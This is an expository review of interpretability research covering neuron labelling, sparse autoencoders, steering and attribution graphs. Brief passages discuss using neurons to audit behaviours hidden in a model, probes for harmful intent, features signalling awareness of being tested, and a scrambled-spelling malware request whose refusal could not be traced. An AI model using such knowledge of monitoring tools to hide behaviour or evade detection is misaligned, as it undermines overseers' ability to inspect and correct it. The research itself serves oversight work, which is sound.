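Cammarata started the OpenAI labelling project and helped write *Zoom In*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he withdrew much of what he had believed about both. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* had ruled out this kind of shared property in 2020.

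Cammarata also reinterprets the claim that the network encodes "car" across dog neurons. In his account, these neurons grouped dogs and cars by pose, and they looked like dog detectors because the visualization tool favoured dogs. More importantly, he reports that no later neuron reads the combination that was supposed to encode "car". If so, there is little reason to think that the network stored "car" this way. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

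Across GoogLeNet as a whole, he attributes the uninterpretable neurons to the network's design. When his group first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained it with standard improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and he finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Instead, the neurons of smaller networks covered broader categories. A single neuron might respond to all kinds of cars, where a larger network had separate neurons for many of those kinds.

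The size comparison is Cammarata's best evidence, because the two theories predict different outcomes, but it depends on his own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret. The people in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments found newer networks no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Those experiments did not include Cammarata's retrained network or single out the last layer, so the two results don't strictly conflict. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* presents evidence that neurons in AlexNet give less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. But AlexNet is older than GoogLeNet, and Cammarata could attribute this result to the network's design as well.

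### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Some neurons in current language models still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains new triggers during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last triggers look unrelated in the finished neuron, but following its training would show how each grew out of the one before.

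Superposition and recursive generalization give different reasons why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron. Under superposition, the network puts them together because they don't interfere with each other, and two other things would have worked as well. Under recursive generalization, they share a neuron because one led to the other, so the combination is informative.

To find out how common mixed neurons are, Cammarata's team carried out a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The neurons in the toy review model each computed one weighted sum and never went below zero. A neuron in Qwen multiplies two such sums together, after a gating step on one of them, and its activation can be strongly positive for some inputs and strongly negative for others. The audit counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. Its estimates were:

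- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- about 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata says that these figures depend on where the auditor sets several thresholds. One is how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who includes the weak activations will count more jobs per neuron. The figures also depend on whether the auditor counts similar things, such as similar idioms in two languages, once or twice. When he looked closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He offers the numbers as a rough guide and says he included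 them partly because early readers felt lost without one.

Some apparent exceptions were caused by faults in the tools. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated passages until the researchers noticed that the next word in many of them was "boat". Their tool had considered only the text before each activation. The correction is fair, and the same fault may also explain some of the low scores that GPT-4's labels received in 2023. But correcting only the exceptions introduces a bias, because a researcher who examines each strange activation until a connection turns up, and then stops, will be left with very few. Examining neurons that already look consistent just as closely might show that some are less consistent than they seem.

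### Critics and a companion paper

The essay had a large, mostly excited audience, but several researchers objected. *Media Monitor* paraphrases three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who had worked with Huang on testing GPT-4's labels, regards the essay as little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and thinks the essay makes the field look further along than it is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. He also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

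Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. A label describes what one neuron responds to, but not how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Similarly, the map of every neuron in *C. elegans* did not show how the worm behaves. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

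Potts's complaint was about the evidence, and Goodfire published more of it in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Many of the model's neurons belong to separate groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few experts.

To test which activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero at every token. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. This partly answers a worry about earlier work on images, where people could predict a unit's most extreme responses but did badly at the 99th percentile. If a neuron has most of its influence when it is strongly active, explaining its strong activations explains most of what it does.

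Tigges and colleagues next tried to count each neuron's functions by tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later neurons use its output. They grouped a neuron's strong activations by these connections and called each group a mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but they describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. This method improves on the audit because it relies less on a person's judgment of whether two passages have the same subject.

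Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after experimenting on it, and a second model had to use the description:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with predicted ones | recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | higher activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

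The first result is less impressive than it looks, because even "American places" would probably be enough to pick out the right passages from random text for a neuron that responds to Colorado. The text-writing task is more demanding, because text based on a wrong description would be unlikely to produce record activations. But it tests only the peak of the neuron's response, and as Geirhos and colleagues proved for pictures, knowing where a function peaks guarantees little about its values elsewhere. The second result is the most useful of the three, because it tests predictions token by token and measures whether they can replace the neuron's actual activations in the model. However, it leaves more than a quarter of the recoverable damage unexplained and covers only strong activations.

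### How many neurons a reader would need

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found the smallest number of neurons that can be kept at each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but they have so many more neurons that the number needed at each token still rose.

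| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every label were perfect, a person couldn't read through everything the model computes, because reading the 286,000 labels for a single token at one per second would take more than three days. The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose from about 8% to about 18% under the same rule, or to 12% if all the neurons were selected from a single pool.

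The study also raises a doubt about mixtures of experts. In two of them, neurons seemed to respond to an unusually narrow range of tokens, but mostly because the model had already sorted the tokens among its experts. A neuron that receives only place names will look like a place-name detector whatever it computes. This is the same illusion as in BERT, except that here the model's own sorting narrows the data. The researchers have not yet tested whether it also occurs in the model that Goodfire studied, where the sorting depends much less on the token's identity.

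Explaining one answer doesn't require every neuron that contributes to the model's predictions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used this to trace how a model reaches particular outputs. If neurons are equally sparse, training a sparse autoencoder needs another justification, such as clearer labels.

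The original theory may also have been right about a different part of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons that read from it and write to it. The stream needs compression much more because it has to carry results between all the layers. She argues that if the neurons also stored features in overlapping directions, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting it would probably take more resources than the compression saved. On this view, the toy network that stores three features in two numbers is a reasonable model of the stream but not of the neurons.

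### Reading a neuron by its effects

Nearly all these labels describe what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what the neuron then adds to the residual stream. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, so its contribution has a fixed direction whatever activates it.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, makes the model more likely to produce the word "John" both when it is asked about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is asked about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are otherwise unrelated, so the neuron would count as polysemantic if judged by what activates it. An existing automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention the name. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their effect on the output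 instead, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although the neurons involved tend to represent concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure counts cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts together. It leaves out neurons that contribute different concepts at different times, so we can't conclude that the other 99% have a single meaning. The John neuron doesn't have a single meaning in every sense either. Someone who monitors a model for signs of hacking and sees this neuron become active can't tell whether it stands for a password cracker or an evangelist.

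Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding to an activation to change the model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that other people had deliberately hidden in a model. Labels that let people do these things are intelligible in the practical sense, even if incomplete.

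### Telling a found theme from an invented one

A label containing "or" can cover any two things. "Cat faces or car fronts" fits the GoogLeNet neuron well, but it is no shorter than the list it replaces and predicts nothing beyond it. "A V shape" is shorter and predicts how the neuron will respond to new images. If that label is right, a V drawn in plain lines should activate the neuron, and so should other objects with the same outline. A cat or car photographed from an angle that hides the V should activate it much less. If a cat's whiskers still activate the neuron without the V, the 2020 reading was closer to the truth.

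Tigges and colleagues' Colorado neuron, which has a rare second mode for tornadoes, shows how easily a reader can supply a theme. The link might be weather, since Colorado has tornadoes, or spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado". Trying "hurricane" would test the first explanation, and trying "avocado" would test the second. The neuron might respond to neither word, which would mean the reader had invented both themes.

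Recursive generalization is harder to test in this way because the things it connects need not share any property. "Iy" and "do it yourself" are linked only by "diy", and a person with a good vocabulary can find a similar link between almost any two phrases. But if the theory is right, the triggers should appear in a particular order. Researchers can look at copies of a model saved at different points in training and check that the neuron responded to "iy" first, then "diy", then the full phrase. Two unconnected triggers appearing at the same time would count against the theory. Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked, but the test would be stronger if someone wrote down the expected order before looking.

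*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a related problem in neuroscience, called reverse inference. Neuroscientists infer what a person is thinking from activity in a brain region, although the same region may be active during many kinds of thought. Judging how far to trust such an inference requires knowing how often it would succeed by chance. To estimate this for neuron labels, a researcher could mix the top passages of two random neurons and ask the labeller for their common theme. If the labeller finds a "related" theme in half of these mixtures, an audit that finds related themes in 97% of real neurons is much less informative than it sounds. Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a baseline for a similar purpose.

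The texts used in the test also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want to understand models mainly to anticipate strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so testing a label on ordinary text is too easy. The post proposes testing on gibberish, patterns that a model must learn within a single prompt, and prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It also suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. inneratom-ai is preparing a labelling study of Cammarata's 90%.

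## Dictionaries of features in language models

A layer has infinitely many directions, so researchers who study directions instead of neurons need a way to choose among them. TCAV starts from a concept that someone has already named. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from the activations alone, and people then examine the entries to see what they might mean. Barez and colleagues trace this approach to sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field used in 1996 to explain what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

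Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to make the neurons themselves readable. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), they describe training language models in which very few neurons, in the extreme case only one, could be active at once. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things because doing so can lower the loss. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and its data contains four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds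 to both. The group gave up on this approach and trained sparse autoencoders to decompose an ordinary model's activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns

The first half, the encoder, reads an activation *x* and computes one number for each entry in the dictionary:

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its number:

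*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *b* and *c*ᵢ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the size of the active features, and λ sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every *f*ᵢ tiny and every *d*ᵢ long. Some later designs limit the number of active features instead. TopK, for example, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero.

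The three directions for cats, cars and boats in the previous section show what the penalty does. One dictionary could have entries pointing right, left, up and down, along the two neurons. Another could have the three directions of the star. Both rebuild every photograph's activation perfectly, but the penalty differs:

| Photograph | Activation | Entries along the neurons | Penalty (λ = 1) | Entries along the star | Penalty (λ = 1) |
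|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | right 1 | 1 | cat 1 | 1 |
| car | (−0.5, 0.87) | left 0.5, up 0.87 | 1.37 | car 1 | 1 |
| boat | (−0.5, −0.87) | left 0.5, down 0.87 | 1.37 | boat 1 | 1 |

Training therefore prefers the star, although nobody has told the autoencoder about cats, cars or boats.

Bricken and colleagues want few active features partly because thousands of feature values can't, in general, be worked out from a few hundred numbers unless nearly all of the values are zero. People can also read only a short list of features, and the wish for something readable influenced other choices too. The group tried a measure of quality based on information theory, but it didn't track how interpretable the features seemed. They relied instead on several rough guides, including inspecting the features to see whether they made sense.

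### From a dictionary entry to the Golden Gate Bridge

The first dictionaries described a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. They set λ to 5, partly because dictionaries with a low loss at that setting tended to have interpretable features. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active at any token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

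Entry 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary started as random numbers, like the others. After training the dictionary, the researchers listed the texts that activated this entry most strongly. Essentially all of them mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers gave the entry that label and tested it in two ways.

Templeton and colleagues first tested whether the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature with that label is active. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 passages from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Passages with strong activations matched the label well, while those with weaker activations often concerned other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges or monuments elsewhere. A post called *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a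 false sense of security, because most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that strong activations have the most influence on the model. Their argument supports the label as a summary of what the feature mostly does, but someone who used the feature to detect bridge-related text would still get many false positives.

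It was harder to test whether the feature is active whenever the bridge comes up, because nobody has an unbiased collection of texts about the bridge. As a basic check, the researchers used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages. In each language, no other feature had a higher average activation. The feature also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the dictionary had been trained only on text.

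The second test was steering, in which the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal activation while the model answered questions. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version suggested spending ten dollars to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

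This is good evidence for the label, because the researchers chose it by looking only at where the feature was active, and then saw matching effects in conversations where it normally wasn't. Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change". It was precise in which numbers it altered, but it made the model bring up the bridge in most answers, even where it was irrelevant. Because the feature was set to ten times its usual maximum, the experiment also reveals little about what the feature does at ordinary strength.

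One feature was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. Raising its activation made the model invent an error message for correct code, and lowering it made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Another feature represented addition. When the researchers raised its activation while the model processed a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

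Setting a feature to zero tests its role at normal strength. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked whether John feels sad or happy. The two features that contributed most to "sad" were for wanting to be alone and for sadness. When features were ranked by activation instead, excluding those of the token that starts every text, wanting to be alone still came first, but the next two were for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and for the word "alone". High activation was a poor guide to which features mattered, as the largest numbers were in the bar chart for "not bad".

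### Whether people could name the features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no measure of interpretability more than human judgement. One of them, Adam Jermyn, scored features from a 4,096-entry dictionary and neurons from the same model without knowing which were which. The score depended on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts that activated the feature and the tokens the feature made more likely.

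The group divided each feature's and neuron's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and took examples from across them, because looking only at the strongest activations can make a polysemantic neuron seem to have one meaning. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median interval for features scored 12, meaning a confident, specific and consistent explanation, and the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0 because he couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

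The difference is large, but it comes from one rater, who belonged to the team, and from a very small model whose neurons may be unusually hard to interpret. Features also did better than neurons when Claude replaced the human rater. Claude wrote an explanation for each feature or neuron from the texts that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether that feature or neuron made a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. This result is more informative than a label's fit to the activating texts, because the autoencoder's training doesn't use a feature's effect on the output.

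For a few features, Bricken and colleagues could count tokens instead of relying on judgement. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens on which one feature is active. That share rises from 25% at the feature's weakest activations to 98% at its strong ones. They acknowledge that they picked these features because they were easy to check this way. Few of the other features correspond to anything a program can count.

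### Larger dictionaries and smaller pieces

Researchers choose how many entries a dictionary has. In the one-layer model, a dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 entries had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Claude 3 Sonnet's "San Francisco" feature split into two features in the 4-million-entry dictionary and eleven in the largest.

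Bricken and colleagues guessed that there is an ideal set of features, which a small dictionary summarises and an unlimited one would list in full. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using dictionaries for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 entries. They inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then rebuilt activations better or worse. An improvement meant that the feature carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, while a decline meant that the smaller dictionary already contained much the same feature, which was now counted twice.

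In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The remaining 879 did have one. A small dictionary therefore leaves some things out altogether, as well as summarizing others more coarsely.

The large dictionaries had a different fault, which was that some of their features were made of simpler parts. Leask and colleagues found this by training a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary. The feature for Albert Einstein broke up into parts for science, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To check whether such parts made sense, they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five options. It succeeded 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the parts explained only 55%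 of the variance in the directions, so they describe the features incompletely.

The penalty that favoured the star also encourages these compounds. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions of length 1 at right angles. A blue square activates both, for a penalty of 2. A single "blue square" entry pointing halfway between them produces the same vector with an activation of only 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six entries needs two features to represent each coloured shape. If the dictionary has room for all nine combinations, it can use one feature for each, even though it has learned nothing new about colours or shapes.

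The same pressure can make a feature fail to activate on obvious examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) cites research on dictionaries that have both a general feature, such as "starts with the letter L", and a specific one for the token "lion". The specific feature can activate in place of the general one, so that "starts with L" stays inactive on "lion". Someone who has seen the general feature activate on dozens of words beginning with L has no way to predict this exception.

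Leask and colleagues conclude that the right dictionary size depends on the task and advise trying several. But some concepts would need very large dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the text. They estimated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million, because about 65% of its 34 million entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

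### Same data, different features

An autoencoder starts from random weights. If a dictionary lists the features that a model uses, the starting weights shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. A matching algorithm then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, once by comparing encoder weights and once by comparing decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison.

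The dictionaries shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries. Training more dictionaries did not eliminate the differences. Among nine trained for Pythia, about 35% of the average dictionary's features appeared in none of the others.

Features shared between dictionaries got better labels on average, but many unshared features were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Researchers therefore cannot dismiss the unshared features as meaningless, and any single dictionary is missing many features that a person would have found just as convincing.

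The result depends on the dictionary's design. Most of these dictionaries used TopK, but those trained with the older penalty on the size of activations, which Anthropic had used for Claude 3 Sonnet, were more stable. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features recurred. Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic-script feature in two separately trained language models, and its activations in one had a correlation of 0.91 with those in the other. However, Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow, and nobody has reported how many features of the 34-million-entry dictionary would recur if it were trained from a different starting point. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations. On that view, we can say that Claude 3 Sonnet has a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, but we can't conclude that the bridge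 is a natural unit of its activations.

### Readable features from untrained networks

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by giving a network random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did the same for dictionaries in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 features from each dictionary. To score each label, a language model was given passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to predict whether the marked tokens had activated the feature.

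The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the trained network did better in the smallest. The researchers also fed a trained model a new random list of numbers for each token, even when a token repeated. Labels for that version scored near chance, so the test can detect when features have no pattern.

A random network can pass because it processes a given word in much the same way each time. A dictionary can therefore recover a feature such as "the word *nature*", which is easy to label, and the label predicts the feature's activations well. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and similarly got a dictionary with many features for single words, along with others they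 couldn't interpret. The usual score for labels doesn't capture this difference between trained and random networks, because a feature can score well by being easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with either the encoder or the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. In a milder version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

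| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The milder version came closest to the trained dictionaries on labels, but its directions could still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to another, learned direction. That is a high similarity in Gemma's residual stream, which has 2,304 numbers per token, because two random directions there typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even so, these dictionaries scored almost the same on the tests as dictionaries that were free to learn anything, so a high score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

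Korznikov and colleagues got clearer evidence from a synthetic dataset whose true features were known. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by combining about 20 of 3,200 invented features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four dictionary designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other designs hardly any. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but a dictionary can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

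### Detecting and steering known concepts

A dictionary might still be useful if its features let people monitor or change a model. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues tested this in *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that compares ways of detecting and steering chosen concepts in language models. Asking the model in the prompt worked best for steering. Sparse autoencoders were worse at detection than simple methods, including taking the difference between two average activations, the method that gave the "striped" direction in the TCAV example.

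A team at Google DeepMind, including Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, also published negative results in 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request not seen in training. Ordinary linear probes on the activations did better than classifiers built from dictionary features, and the team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite both studies among the reasons to doubt that dictionaries find meaningful features.

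Part of this has a less damaging explanation. A probe learns from labelled examples of the concept it has to detect, while a dictionary has to cover everything in the text and may split the concept, merge it with others or leave it out. Shone and Dunlap's neurons, also not trained for the task, usually performed worse than trained classifiers too. But the comparison is fair for anyone who needs a detector, since they will usually have some examples to train on.

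### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Kenny Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Researchers who want to detect a known concept, such as harmful requests, can collect examples of it, but they can't do this for concepts they haven't thought of. TCAV failed for this reason when Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a blur that nobody suspected.

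The three base64 features in the one-layer model are a small example of such a discovery. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but at first the researchers couldn't find a rule for the third. Then they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It turned out to respond to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers hadn't expected a one-layer model to make this distinction, so they would have had no reason to train a probe for it.

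The failures in the earlier tests matter less for this purpose. A researcher who finds an interesting feature can collect new examples, train a probe and run experiments, so a messy feature may be good enough as a lead. Failing to find a feature is much less informative, because another dictionary might contain it. For example, if a dictionary had no feature for deception, that would be poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception. Researchers also need to check that the features they find reflect something the model has learned, since a dictionary can pick up patterns in the text that would appear even in a network with random weights.

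Anthropic was still using dictionaries to find leads in 2026. According to Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, researchers usually find conversations in which a model behaves in a worrying way, then look at which features are active in them. Some of these features point to more general tendencies, such as distress or an awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use such a feature as a probe on other conversations, or include it in an attribution graph, a diagram of how features lead to an output.

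The main difficulty is the amount of reading, since even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Many of these come from features that concern grammar or word choice, which Der and colleagues call "boring". They therefore tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation and training a dictionary on the averages, so that a long answer gets a single list of features. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

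When a language model compared the two kinds of list for many turns, it preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it used a list to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often included specific words from the conversation. Der and colleagues present this as preliminary work, and they haven't shown that people who read the shorter lists notice more of a model's worrying behaviour.

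## Diagrams of how a model adds numbers and counts characters

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model gets from one prompt to one output token. Boxes stand for features, and arrows stand for the effect of one feature on another. The graph includes the weights that connect the features, which a list of active features leaves out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to draw such graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

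### From a model to a diagram

A language model alternates between attention layers, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replace the neurons with more readable units, the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict what the neurons in that layer and all later ones will add to the stream. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of about 235 are active at each token. The features only approximate the neurons. In a smaller model with 18 layers, the version built from features chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

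Letting a feature write to many layers makes the diagram easier to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. But the longer diagram showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforcing each other, which the shorter one leaves out. If the model itself works that way, the shorter diagram is less faithful to it.

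To explain a particular answer, the researchers then add corrections for the features' errors on that prompt. These corrections, called error nodes, make the replacement's output identical to the model's, so the match isn't evidence that the two work the same way. Error nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in, and researchers can't label them. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

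They also copy the model's attention pattern, which sets how much each token reads from each earlier one, and hold it fixed. This makes the arrows simple to calculate:

arrow from *s* to *t* = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In a graph of the toy review model for "not bad", the arrows into the final total would be −2 from neuron 3 and +4 from neuron 4. The drawback of making the arrows add up is that a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(B)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

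The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A pruning program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths and removes the least influential, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explanation. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although an answer may depend on a feature having been switched off.

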